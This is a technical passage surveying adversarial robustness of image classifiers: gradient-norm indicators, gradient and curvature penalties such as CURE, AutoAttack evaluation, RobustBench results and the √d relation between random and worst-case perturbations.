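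Yet the gradient norm of 500 is inconsistent with the loss. Singla and colleagues' formula implies that the sum of the absolute entries of the loss Hessian is at least p/(1 − p) times the square of the loss gradient's l1 norm, where p is the probability of the correct class. For an image with p above one half, a loss gradient norm of 500 would make that sum greater than 250,000.

The numbers do fit if the gradient is taken from F and the Hessian from the loss. With two classes, the entrywise norm of the loss Hessian is p(1 − p) × 500², which equals 1.26 at p = 0.999995, corresponding to a margin of about 12. The robust network's figures give p = 0.9998 and a margin of about 8.5. Such high confidence is common on MNIST. This reconstruction is rough because it relies on summary figures. If it is right, the indicator combined derivatives of two different functions, and its second number carries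 no information about the curvature of F.

In the same reconstruction, the linear model's flip distances are 12/500, or about 0.024 per pixel, for the natural network and 8.5/50, or 0.17, for the robust one. The robust network correctly gets the larger distance, but 0.17 is far too short for most images, since the network remained 88% accurate under the strongest attack on the *mnist challenge* leaderboard, which allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Either individual images differ widely from the averages, or F is less steep further out than at the image itself.

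### How far the gradient norm can be trusted

Later measurements support the gradient half of the indicator. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) examined networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one transformer network, the average l1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. For the adversarially trained network, the average was 11 on images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack and 76 on images that did not. These are gradients of the loss, so they depend on the network's confidence as well as the slope of F.

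A gradient norm without a margin is hard to compare across networks, because rescaling the logits changes the norm without changing any decision. The tenfold gap between 500 and 50 could partly come from a difference in scale. Yu and colleagues examined this problem in 2019. When they scaled an undefended CIFAR-10 network up and down by a factor of 100, an older sharpness measure changed from 22.7 to 109.6 and 0.095.

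The replacement indicator normalises the logits and then searches the whole allowed neighbourhood for the point where the network's output differs most from its output at the image. Its value stayed between 57.9 and 59.5 under the same rescaling. It no longer relies on derivatives at one point, but the search is a gradient ascent much like an attack, so it meets only part of the original aim.

### Training with a gradient penalty

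Yu and colleagues also used the indicator to guide training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the size of the input gradient and without adversarial examples. They then attacked it with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps, and compared it with a network trained by min-max training, the form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues use. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a recent version of the gradient penalty on ImageNet, using the much stronger AutoAttack.

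| Experiment | Radius per pixel | Accuracy with gradient penalty | Accuracy with adversarial training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, BIM | 3/255 | 54.6% | 64.2% | 9.6 |
| | 9/255 | 20.3% | 41.1% | 20.8 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ImageNet, AutoAttack | 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 0.4 |
| | 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | 1.2 |
| | 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | 4.5 |

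Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit fades as the radius leaves the range where the Taylor approximation holds. The widening gap with adversarial training is better evidence of this than a lower score at a larger radius, since every network does worse as the budget grows. The penalty controls the slope only at the image, while adversarial training also uses points near the edge of the budget. Part of the gap may instead arise because adversarial training targets a particular radius. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that their gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might have been larger if the rival network had been trained at those radii instead of at 4/255.

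In 2019, Yu and colleagues tested another group's gradient penalty using a 30-step PGD attack at 8/255. Three CIFAR-10 networks trained with the penalty scored between 16.0% and 18.7%, compared with 39.1% to 44.3% with min-max adversarial training and almost zero with no defence.

The choice of activation function also matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared versions of one ImageNet network that differed only in this choice. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version scored 6.8% under AutoAttack and the version with GELU, which is smooth, scored 30.0%. With adversarial training, the two scored 31.6% and 32.6%. They attribute the ReLU version's low score with the penalty to the need to differentiate the gradient during training, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches. The ReLU network's accuracy on unaltered images also fell to 16.9%, so the result was mainly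 a failure of training and not a test of how well a small gradient predicts robustness.

### What the 2018 scores are worth today

The attacks on the 2018 CIFAR-10 networks ran for 10 steps, which is weak by current standards. An attack can miss a label flip that exists, so each score is an upper limit on the network's true accuracy at that radius. Stronger attacks can lower this limit, as the *mnist challenge* leaderboard shows. At 0.3 per pixel, the robust network was 96.4% accurate under FGSM and 92.5% under PGD with 100 steps. Restarting PGD from 50 random points lowered this to 89.6%, and the best submitted attack lowered it to 88.0%.

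More steps do not help an attack if the gradient of its loss vanishes. Yu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with defensive distillation, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. The network kept 72.3% accuracy under 30 steps of PGD on that loss, but 30 steps on F reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Their reason for plotting F in 2018 therefore also supports using it as the target of an attack.

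Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to this loss and to PGD's fixed step size. Their AutoAttack suite combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same search on a difference of logits divided by another difference of logits, so that rescaling the network has no effect;
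- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The first three attacks in the suite run for 100 iterations at a time. Croce and Hein applied the suite to over 50 published models. In all but two cases, they found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

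AutoAttack also succeeds on some images whose small gradients wrongly suggest robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an undefended ImageNet network on which ten-step PGD failed for 0.25% of the images. The loss gradient had an average norm of 0.03 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the images where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack caused the network to misclassify every image on which PGD had failed, even though the indicator's logic would rate them as extremely robust.

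Croce and Hein present the suite as a minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the wider checklist that evaluators now follow, which includes running several different attacks, checking that each has converged, and using adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. For a gradient penalty, an adaptive attack would start away from the image, where the penalty has not flattened the slope.

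## Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss

A small gradient at an image protects it only as far as the gradient stays small, and the Hessian measures how fast the gradient changes. Adversarial training remains effective at larger radii than a gradient penalty, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether it works by making the gradient change more slowly. They used a quadratic model to bound the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, and measured the Hessian of the loss before and after adversarial training. They then trained networks with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples.

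### The shortest perturbation that reaches the threshold

Their theorem concerns two classes, so the label flips where the loss ℓ reaches a threshold t, here log 2. Write ∇ℓ and H for the gradient and Hessian of the loss, not of F. The smallest flip, r*, is the perturbation r of least l2 length for which the quadratic model of the loss, ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ·r + ½ r·H·r, reaches t. Finding r* exactly takes a search over all directions, but four numbers are enough to bracket its length:

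- c, the rise in loss needed for a flip, t − ℓ(x)
- a, the length of the loss gradient
- ν, the largest eigenvalue of H, which the theorem assumes is not negative
- b, the size of the gradient's component along u, the unit eigenvector that belongs to ν

The bounds are

2c ÷ (a + √(a² + 2νc)) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ 2c ÷ (b + √(b² + 2νc))

Each side is the flip formula for a single direction, with c in place of the margin and ν as the bending.

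The lower bound follows from bounding each term for a perturbation of length r. The gradient term is at most ar, reached when the perturbation points along the gradient. The curvature term is at most ½νr², reached when the perturbation points along u. The modelled loss therefore rises by at most ar + ½νr². A perturbation can reach the threshold only if ar + ½νr² ≥ c, and solving for r gives the left-hand side.

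The upper bound follows from considering a perturbation of length r along u, with its sign chosen so that the gradient term is not negative. This perturbation raises the modelled loss by br + ½νr², which equals c when r equals the right-hand side of the bound. The shortest perturbation that raises the modelled loss by c therefore cannot be longer than this one.

The lower bound assumes that a single perturbation gets the full benefit of both the slope and the curvature. That is possible only if the gradient is parallel to u, in which case b = a and the two bounds are equal. Otherwise the upper bound is larger, by a factor of at most a/b.

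With a, b and c fixed, a larger ν lowers both bounds. In this sense, the theorem shows that curvature harms robustness. A steeper gradient also lowers both bounds, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that forcing gradients to be small can prevent gradient attacks from finding flips that still exist.

They also give a simpler version, c/a − 2νc²/a³ ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ c/b. The lower bound is the linear model's flip distance, c/a, minus a correction for curvature. The correction is larger than this distance when νc exceeds a²/2, so the lower bound is informative only when the curvature is small.

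### The bounds on the four-unit network

The proof does not require the function to be a loss, so it also applies to −F, which rises to zero at a flip, with the margin as c. For the hand-worked network at margin 1, c = 1, a = 1 and ν = 8. The eigenvector u points along x₂ and the gradient has no component in that direction, so b = 0. The lower bound is 2/(1 + √17) = 0.390 and the upper bound is 2/√16 = 0.5. The quadratic model's nearest flip, at 0.484, lies between them.

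The true nearest flip, at 0.516, lies outside the theorem's bounds. The theorem has no remainder term, like the bound behind the 2018 indicator, so it covers only the quadratic model. At margin 8 the bounds are 1.29 and 1.41, which contain the model's distance of 1.41 but not the true distance of 2.28. The simpler version gives no useful bounds even at margin 1, where it places the flip between −15 and infinity.

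### Curvature over a step of finite length

Computing a full CIFAR-10 Hessian is expensive, but one can estimate its eigenvalues from products of H with chosen vectors z, and each product needs only two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) ÷ h

As h shrinks to zero, this becomes the exact product. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept h finite because an attack moves the image a finite distance, and curvature at a single point may reflect very local variation that doesn't affect where the label flips. They give ReLU networks as the extreme case, since the Hessian of the logits is exactly zero even though the gradient changes from place to place.

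In the four-unit network, the measured curvature depends strongly on the step size. The slope of F along x₂ is −4 tanh(2x₂), so the curvature measured from the origin over a step h is −4 tanh(2h)/h. This is −8 for a vanishing step, −6.1 for h = 0.5 and −2.0 for h = 2. If the units are a hundred times sharper, the exact second derivative at the origin is −800, but the measurement at h = 0.5 understates its magnitude, giving only −8. At x₂ = 0.5, the measurement overstates the magnitude instead, because the sharp network's second derivative is practically zero there, while a step of length 1 back across the strip again gives −8.

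Putting the finite-step value into the quadratic model improves some predictions. At margin 8, the true flip along the x₂ axis is at 2.35. The exact second derivative predicts 1.41 (40% too short), and the value measured over h = 2 predicts 2.83 (21% too long). Some error remains because the quadratic model assumes the slope changes at a constant rate over the step. Choosing h also requires knowing roughly how far away the flip is.

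### Eigenvalues before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, after ordinary training and trained it further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. They ran 20 more passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Because they started from a trained network, they could attribute the changes to the adversarial examples more confidently than if they had compared two networks trained from scratch.

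They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 random test images, sorted them and averaged the sorted lists. In the original network, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. After fine-tuning, the large ones were much smaller on both datasets. In plots on random planes through an image, the decision boundary was also flatter and further from the image than before fine-tuning.

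Those plots covered a few planes, but Paiton and colleagues have since measured the boundary's curvature directly, using differences of logits at points where two classes tie. They found that the training method mattered more than the architecture, and that boundaries were flatter after adversarial training. This difference was clearest in the directions where the boundary is closest and weaker in random directions. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, so the largest eigenvalue alone is not enough to describe its shape.

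The fine-tuning also changed the direction of greatest curvature. Over 1,000 test images, the average alignment between the loss gradient and the top eigenvector, b/a in the notation above, rose from 0.43 to 0.90. Two random directions in a space of this size would have an alignment of about 0.02. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the bounds are approximately tight in practice. That seems fair for the fine-tuned network, where an alignment of 0.90 keeps the bounds within 11% of each other, but at the 0.43 measured before fine-tuning, the upper bound can be 2.3 times the lower one.

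The softmax may explain much of this alignment. If F has no curvature and one rival class dominates, the loss Hessian is p(1 − p)·g gᵀ. Its only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to the gradient direction, so the alignment is exactly 1. The alignment should therefore rise towards 1 if fine-tuning reduces the curvature of F and leaves the softmax as the main source of curvature.

### The gap between one-step and many-step attacks

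A less curved loss should also narrow the gap between FGSM and PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, l-infinity version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

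Fine-tuning made the network harder to fool and narrowed the gap in error rate between FGSM and 20-step PGD from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. FGSM, which takes only one gradient step, caused 62% as many errors as PGD before fine-tuning and 90% as many afterwards. The gradient at the image had become a much better guide to the perturbations that flip the label.

The gap between the two attacks is only indirect evidence about a local model, because it depends on whether the gradient points in a useful direction, not on whether the local model correctly predicts the loss at the end of the step. A small gap can also occur because both attacks fail for the same reason, such as vanishing gradients.

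In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured the linear model's largest error in predicting the loss within the allowed neighbourhood of each training image. They used wide residual networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and different numbers of PGD steps. The largest error was around 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. The loss at the decision boundary is at most 2.30, so an error of 10 makes the linear model useless for predicting flips, while an error of 0.1 makes it usable for most images. How much adversarial training straightens the loss therefore depends on how the training is done, and networks trained against a one-step attack can end up with a less linear loss (see "Training on a local model, and how it fails").

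### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Lower curvature might make adversarially trained networks robust, or it might only be a side effect of the training. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the curvature without training on adversarial examples and checked whether the networks became more robust. They called their method CURE (curvature regularization).

The natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. Averaging over many vectors is expensive, and most directions have almost no curvature to reduce. CURE uses a single direction instead, the sign of the loss gradient scaled to unit length, because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high. With the finite-step formula and the constant 1/h² absorbed into the weight of the penalty, the added term is

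‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

They fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 passes through the data, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five and then holding it there. The penalty's weight was 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger WideResNet. Training with the penalty takes two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for training against a strong adversary.

The unit of h is unclear. The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, and on that scale a step of length 1.5 moves each of the 3,072 entries by 0.027, about 1/300 of the attack budget of 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step would move each entry by 6.9/255, close to the full budget of 8/255. The 0 to 1 scale fits the stated purpose of a finite h much better.

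They tested the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with 20-step PGD, and an SVHN network at 12/255 with 10 steps. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.9% | 28.4% | 33% |

CURE recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training but reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.9% to 81.2% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues of the CURE-trained network ended up close to those of the adversarially fine-tuned network. Although the penalty acted in one direction per image, an estimate of the sum of all squared eigenvalues also fell throughout training, while accuracy under attack rose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap in robustness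 comes either from effects beyond second order or from a poor choice of h and penalty weight.

They also checked for gradient masking. Raising PGD to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient because it estimates slopes from loss values at nearby points, so the gradient-based PGD was still the stronger attack.

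### CURE under later attacks

Unlike many defences of that period, CURE kept most of its reported robustness when other researchers tested it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on two of its CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.7% for one and from 41.4% to 38.5% for the other. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar drop, from 47.0% to 44.0%, while several other defences lost between 20 and 40 percentage points.

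Nearly all of CURE's drop from its published accuracy came from changing what the attack maximised. AutoAttack's search on the cross-entropy loss left the smaller network with 36.7% accuracy, about the published figure, and the same kind of search on differences of logits reduced this to 33.7%. The cross-entropy loss was therefore a slightly worse target than F. The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 43.5%, so the network's gradients were informative.

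Qin and colleagues give the fairest comparison with adversarial training, because they retrained both methods on the same architecture with softplus units. They used three attacks of increasing strength, and the strongest targets each wrong class separately.

| Network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, as published | 39.8% | 38.9% | 37.6% |
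| CURE, retrained | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |

Retrained CURE was 8.2 points behind adversarial training under the weak attack but only 3.4 points behind under the strongest, because the adversarially trained network lost 8.0 points between the two and CURE lost 3.1. A comparison based on weak attacks would have understated how much of the benefit of adversarial training a curvature penalty can provide. Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement of their retrained networks over the published ones largely to the learning-rate schedule, so tuning probably explains part of the original shortfall.

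### The best robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Scores have since risen far above both methods' early results. In April 2026, CURE ranked 87th on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 38.5% accuracy under attack, and the network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, and its accuracy under attack was 73.71%.

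MeanSparse adds an operator to that same network after training and raises its AutoAttack score to 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore lists it as the most robust of 98 models. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the operator lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without the operator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 72.03% for a transformer trained on 50 million synthetic images.

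These networks still rely on adversarial training, as do all competitive models on the leaderboard, according to Huang and colleagues. Their own comparisons show how much scale contributes to the scores. A recent form of adversarial training scored 55.3% on a mid-sized network without synthetic images, and 70.7% on a larger one with 50 million of them. CURE's low rank is therefore little evidence about curvature, since nobody on the leaderboard has tested a curvature penalty with the same data and network size.

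### Linearity as the cause and linearity as the protection

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation" and suggested that more nonlinear models might do better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a more linear loss makes a network more robust, and called this somewhat surprising in light of the earlier view. Much of the conflict disappears once slope and bending are separated. The single-direction flip formula shows both effects at a margin of 1:

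| Initial rate of fall of F | Downward bending | Predicted flip distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −1 | no flip |

The argument from high dimension is about slope, because a function that falls steeply in a straight line reaches zero without levelling off. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, whose decision function has no curvature, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%, and FGSM at 0.25 per pixel raised that to 99%. Low curvature alone therefore does not make a classifier robust. This is consistent with the theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which compares functions with the same slope and the same distance to the threshold.

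Qin and colleagues show that an allowed perturbation changes the loss by at most the size of the gradient term plus the largest error of the linear model in the neighbourhood. If both are small, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss much. The gradient term is large in logistic regression, and the error of the linear model is large in a network with a small gradient but a sharply curved loss.

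The sign of the curvature also matters, as the last row of the table shows. When F curves upward, it can level off before reaching zero. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted this kind of nonlinearity, in functions that stay nearly constant around each training point and change in between. Such a function is flat and straight near the data and bends strongly further out, so it would satisfy both them and those who favour low curvature. CURE penalises curvature of either sign, including the upward curvature that can prevent misclassification.

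Researchers still disagree about how linear ordinary networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence of linearity. In the undefended ResNet-18 at 4/255, that one step accounted for most of the errors, but it missed more than a third of the images that PGD could flip, which would not happen in a linear network. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) divided the straight line from an image to its FGSM example into the exact pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. They found that the two ends lie on different pieces and that the network is less linear in this direction than in random ones, so they rejected the linear explanation's core assumption. Their objection is weaker than it sounds, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes hardly differ. The size of the change in slope determines the flip distance, and counting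 pieces does not measure it.

The CURE experiments also don't separate the effect of F's curvature from that of its slope. Suppose F is linear and there are two classes. The loss gradient is then −(1 − p)·g, where g is the gradient of F and p is the predicted probability of the true class. The CURE penalty equals the square of the drop in p over the step, multiplied by ‖g‖². Training can lower this penalty by making F less steep, even though F has no curvature. Adversarial training has the same ambiguity, since it lowers input gradients as well as Hessian eigenvalues. Determining how much each contributes would require measuring the gradient and finite-step curvature of F itself on the same images before and after training.

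Too little curvature in the activation function can also reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation's maximum second derivative and trained networks adversarially with each version. Across several architectures, datasets and training methods, the networks were most robust when this maximum was between 4 and 10. Ordinary softplus has a maximum of 0.25 and would need a sharpness β between 16 and 40 to reach that range. They attribute the lower robustness below the range to networks being unable to represent complex enough functions, and the lower robustness above it to sharper minima of the training loss, which generalise poorly.

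## Random noise, worst-case noise and the bending of the decision boundary

The label flips where F reaches zero, so the shape of the surface F = 0 determines how far a perturbation has to go in each direction to flip it. That shape also explains why, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013, networks that a tiny, well-chosen perturbation can fool often tolerate much larger random noise.

### From gradient and Hessian to boundary curvature

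Take a point on the boundary, and let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of F there. Move a short distance t along a unit direction v tangent to the boundary, then a much shorter distance s along the gradient, which points to the side where the label is right. To leading order,

F ≈ ‖g‖·s + ½t²·(v·H·v)

Staying on the boundary means keeping F at zero, so s = −t²(v·H·v)/(2‖g‖). A circle of radius R departs from its tangent line by about t²/(2R). Matching the two gives the boundary curvature in the direction v:

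κ(v) = 1/R = −(v·H·v) ÷ ‖g‖

With this sign, κ is positive where the boundary wraps around the image and negative where it bulges towards the image. Some papers omit the minus sign or subtract the logits in the opposite order, so the sign of the same surface's curvature can differ between papers.

The formula gives the expected curvature for a sphere. Suppose the correct class occupies a ball of radius r around the origin, with F = r² − x·x. On the surface, the gradient has length 2r and the Hessian is −2 times the identity matrix, so κ = 2/(2r) = 1/r in every tangent direction. If the rival class occupies the ball instead, F changes sign and κ = −1/r.

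In d dimensions the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures, the values of κ along a special set of perpendicular tangent directions that includes the most and least curved ones. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, computed them by removing the part of H that lies along the gradient, dividing by ‖g‖ and taking the eigenvalues. In networks with random weights, they found that some principal curvatures of the boundary grew exponentially with depth.

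Dividing by ‖g‖ makes boundary curvature independent of the scale of the logits, since multiplying F by ten multiplies both g and H by ten. A smaller Hessian therefore does not guarantee a flatter boundary. Adversarial training lowers both the gradient and the Hessian of the loss (see "Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss"), but if F's gradient and Hessian both halved, the curvature of its boundary would not change.

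Boundary curvature also limits where the nearest label flip can be. Suppose an image lies at a distance D from a boundary point, along the gradient at that point. A neighbouring boundary point, t to the side, has a squared distance from the image of about D² + t²(1 − κD). If κ is larger than 1/D, the neighbour is closer, so the original point was not the nearest. Every principal curvature at the nearest boundary point is therefore at most 1/D, but it can be arbitrarily negative. In the four-unit network, the boundary point straight ahead has κ = 8, so it stops being the nearest flip once the margin exceeds 1/8.

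### The √d law for a flat boundary

For a flat boundary, the worst-case perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and has length D. Let n be the unit normal to the boundary and v a unit vector in another direction, with its sign chosen so that it points toward the boundary. A step of length t along v covers only t·|n·v| of the distance to the boundary, so the label flips at t = D/|n·v|.

If v is a random unit vector, the squares of its d components add up to 1 and no direction is favored, so (n·v)² averages 1/d. A typical |n·v| is therefore about 1/√d, and random noise has to be about √d times longer than the worst-case perturbation to reach the decision boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the factor is about 55.

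The factor varies a lot between random directions. In high dimensions, √d·(n·v) closely follows a standard normal distribution. For CIFAR-10, half of all random lines through the image reach the boundary within a distance of 82D, and one in twenty reach it within 28D.

Suppose D is 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The worst-case perturbation, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.5/255, which is invisible. Random noise 55 times longer changes each value by about 25/255, which looks like heavy grain.

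*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) introduced an intermediate case called semi-random noise, the shortest perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace that flips the label. With a flat boundary, the best direction is the projection of n onto the subspace. The squared length of this projection averages m/d, by the same argument as before, so the perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as D. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, this factor is only 10. An attacker who can optimise over even a small random subspace is therefore much more dangerous than random noise.

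The case m = 1 was already known for linear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that a linear classifier's robustness to uniform random noise is √d times its worst-case robustness, up to constants. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the result to other kinds of noise and to boundaries that are approximately flat near the image.

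An attacker restricted to a subspace needs a larger perturbation, by a factor that depends on the norm. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that the success of attacks limited to size ε in an m-dimensional subspace depends on ε·(m/d)^(1/q), where p is the norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the l2 norm, q = 2, which gives the √(m/d) of Fawzi and colleagues, so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs an ε 10 times larger. For the l-infinity norm, q = 1, and the same attacker needs an ε 100 times larger. The linear model predicts the l-infinity result when the subspace is a random set of pixels, because the fall in F is then ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of those pixels, which is proportional to their number.

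### How flat the boundary has to be

In the flat-boundary argument, random noise travels a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary, about √d·D, where d is the input dimension and D is the distance from the input to the boundary. At distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R has moved about t²/(2R) from its tangent plane. With t = √d·D, the shift is dD²/(2R), which is small compared with D only if R is much larger than dD/2. For CIFAR-10, dD/2 is about 1,500D. Noise in an m-dimensional subspace travels less far, so the requirement on R is m times weaker.

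Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides, taking the smallest of the largest balls that fit anywhere on it, and defining κ as one divided by that radius. This is stricter than a local curvature, because a large ball also fails to fit between two nearly flat sheets that lie close together. Their condition is

κ·D ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)·(m/d)

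where ζ₂ is a correction that depends on m and on an allowed failure probability. If the condition holds, the semi-random flip distance divided by D lies between 0.875·√ζ₁ and 1.45·√ζ₂ times √(d/m), where ζ₁ is a second correction. Both corrections approach 1 for large m.

The table puts d = 3,072 into these formulas, for one rival class and a guarantee that holds with probability at least 80%.

| Subspace dimension m | √(d/m) | Smallest allowed radius of curvature | Guaranteed range of the flip distance |
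|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.0 | 23 D | 1.6 D to 3.1 D |
| 31 | 10.0 | 1,200 D | 6.5 D to 23 D |
| 1 | 55.4 | 17,000,000 D | 15 D to 2,650 D |

For purely random noise, the theorem is close to useless on images of this size. With D = 0.1, the allowed radius would be at least 1.7 million, while the space of possible CIFAR-10 images is only 55 from corner to corner. The radius is this large mainly because ζ₂ is about 1,100 at m = 1, since a few random lines run almost parallel to the boundary. Even with ζ₂ set to 1, the radius would have to exceed 15,000 D. For moderately large subspaces, the condition and the guaranteed range are both more reasonable.

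The law can hold under a much weaker condition, because a random direction does not typically have the worst curvature. The average of κ(v) over random tangent directions is the mean of the principal curvatures. If the principal curvatures sum to K, a typical random direction has a curvature of about K/d, and over a distance of √d·D the boundary shifts by about K·D²/2. The factors of d cancel, so the shift relative to D is about K·D/2.

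Suppose the boundary curves in only one direction, with a radius of curvature of 10 D. Then K·D = 0.1, and the typical distance for random noise changes by only about 5%, although the theorem's condition fails by a factor of more than a thousand. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel in K. The distance estimate assumes that a quadratic model of the boundary holds out to 55 D, and real boundaries may change shape well before that.

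### The measured ratios

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four trained networks. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest perturbation in the whole space and in a random subspace, divided the subspace length by the whole-space length, and multiplied by √(m/d). A result of 1 means the ratio matches the law exactly. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/64 | m/d = 1/100 |
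|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages never differ from the law by more than 10%. Some of the excess over 1 would occur even if the boundary were flat, because the flip distance is the reciprocal of a random length, and short lengths raise the average reciprocal more than long ones lower it. For a single flat boundary and m/d = 1/100, this effect is about 11% on MNIST, where m is only 8, but 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet.

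The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks therefore show a real excess of several percentage points. Their boundaries may bulge slightly towards the images, which would put the boundaries further away in sideways directions, or the search within the subspace may have missed the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The MNIST network falls below the prediction for a flat boundary, possibly because there are nine other classes, and a class whose boundary is not the nearest overall can be the nearest within the subspace.

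The measurements stop at 1% of the dimensions, so they do not test purely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues show one example of that case, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels as an artichoke after random noise, after semi-random noise with m = 10 and after a worst-case perturbation. The factor √d is close to 400 for this network, so the random noise is plainly visible. The semi-random perturbation is much less visible because the factor drops to about 120.

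Another demonstration restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. This gave a subspace with d/m = 228, for which the law predicts a factor of 15, although a subspace made of words is not truly random. The perturbation changed the label to "pineapple" without visibly changing the image.

Fawzi and colleagues inferred from the law's accuracy that the boundaries have little curvature. Because κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they instead plotted the boundary in planes containing the worst-case perturbation and a random direction. The lines were nearly straight except where the boundaries of two classes met. The curvature in these plots satisfied the theorem's condition for subspaces with as few as 0.1% of the dimensions.

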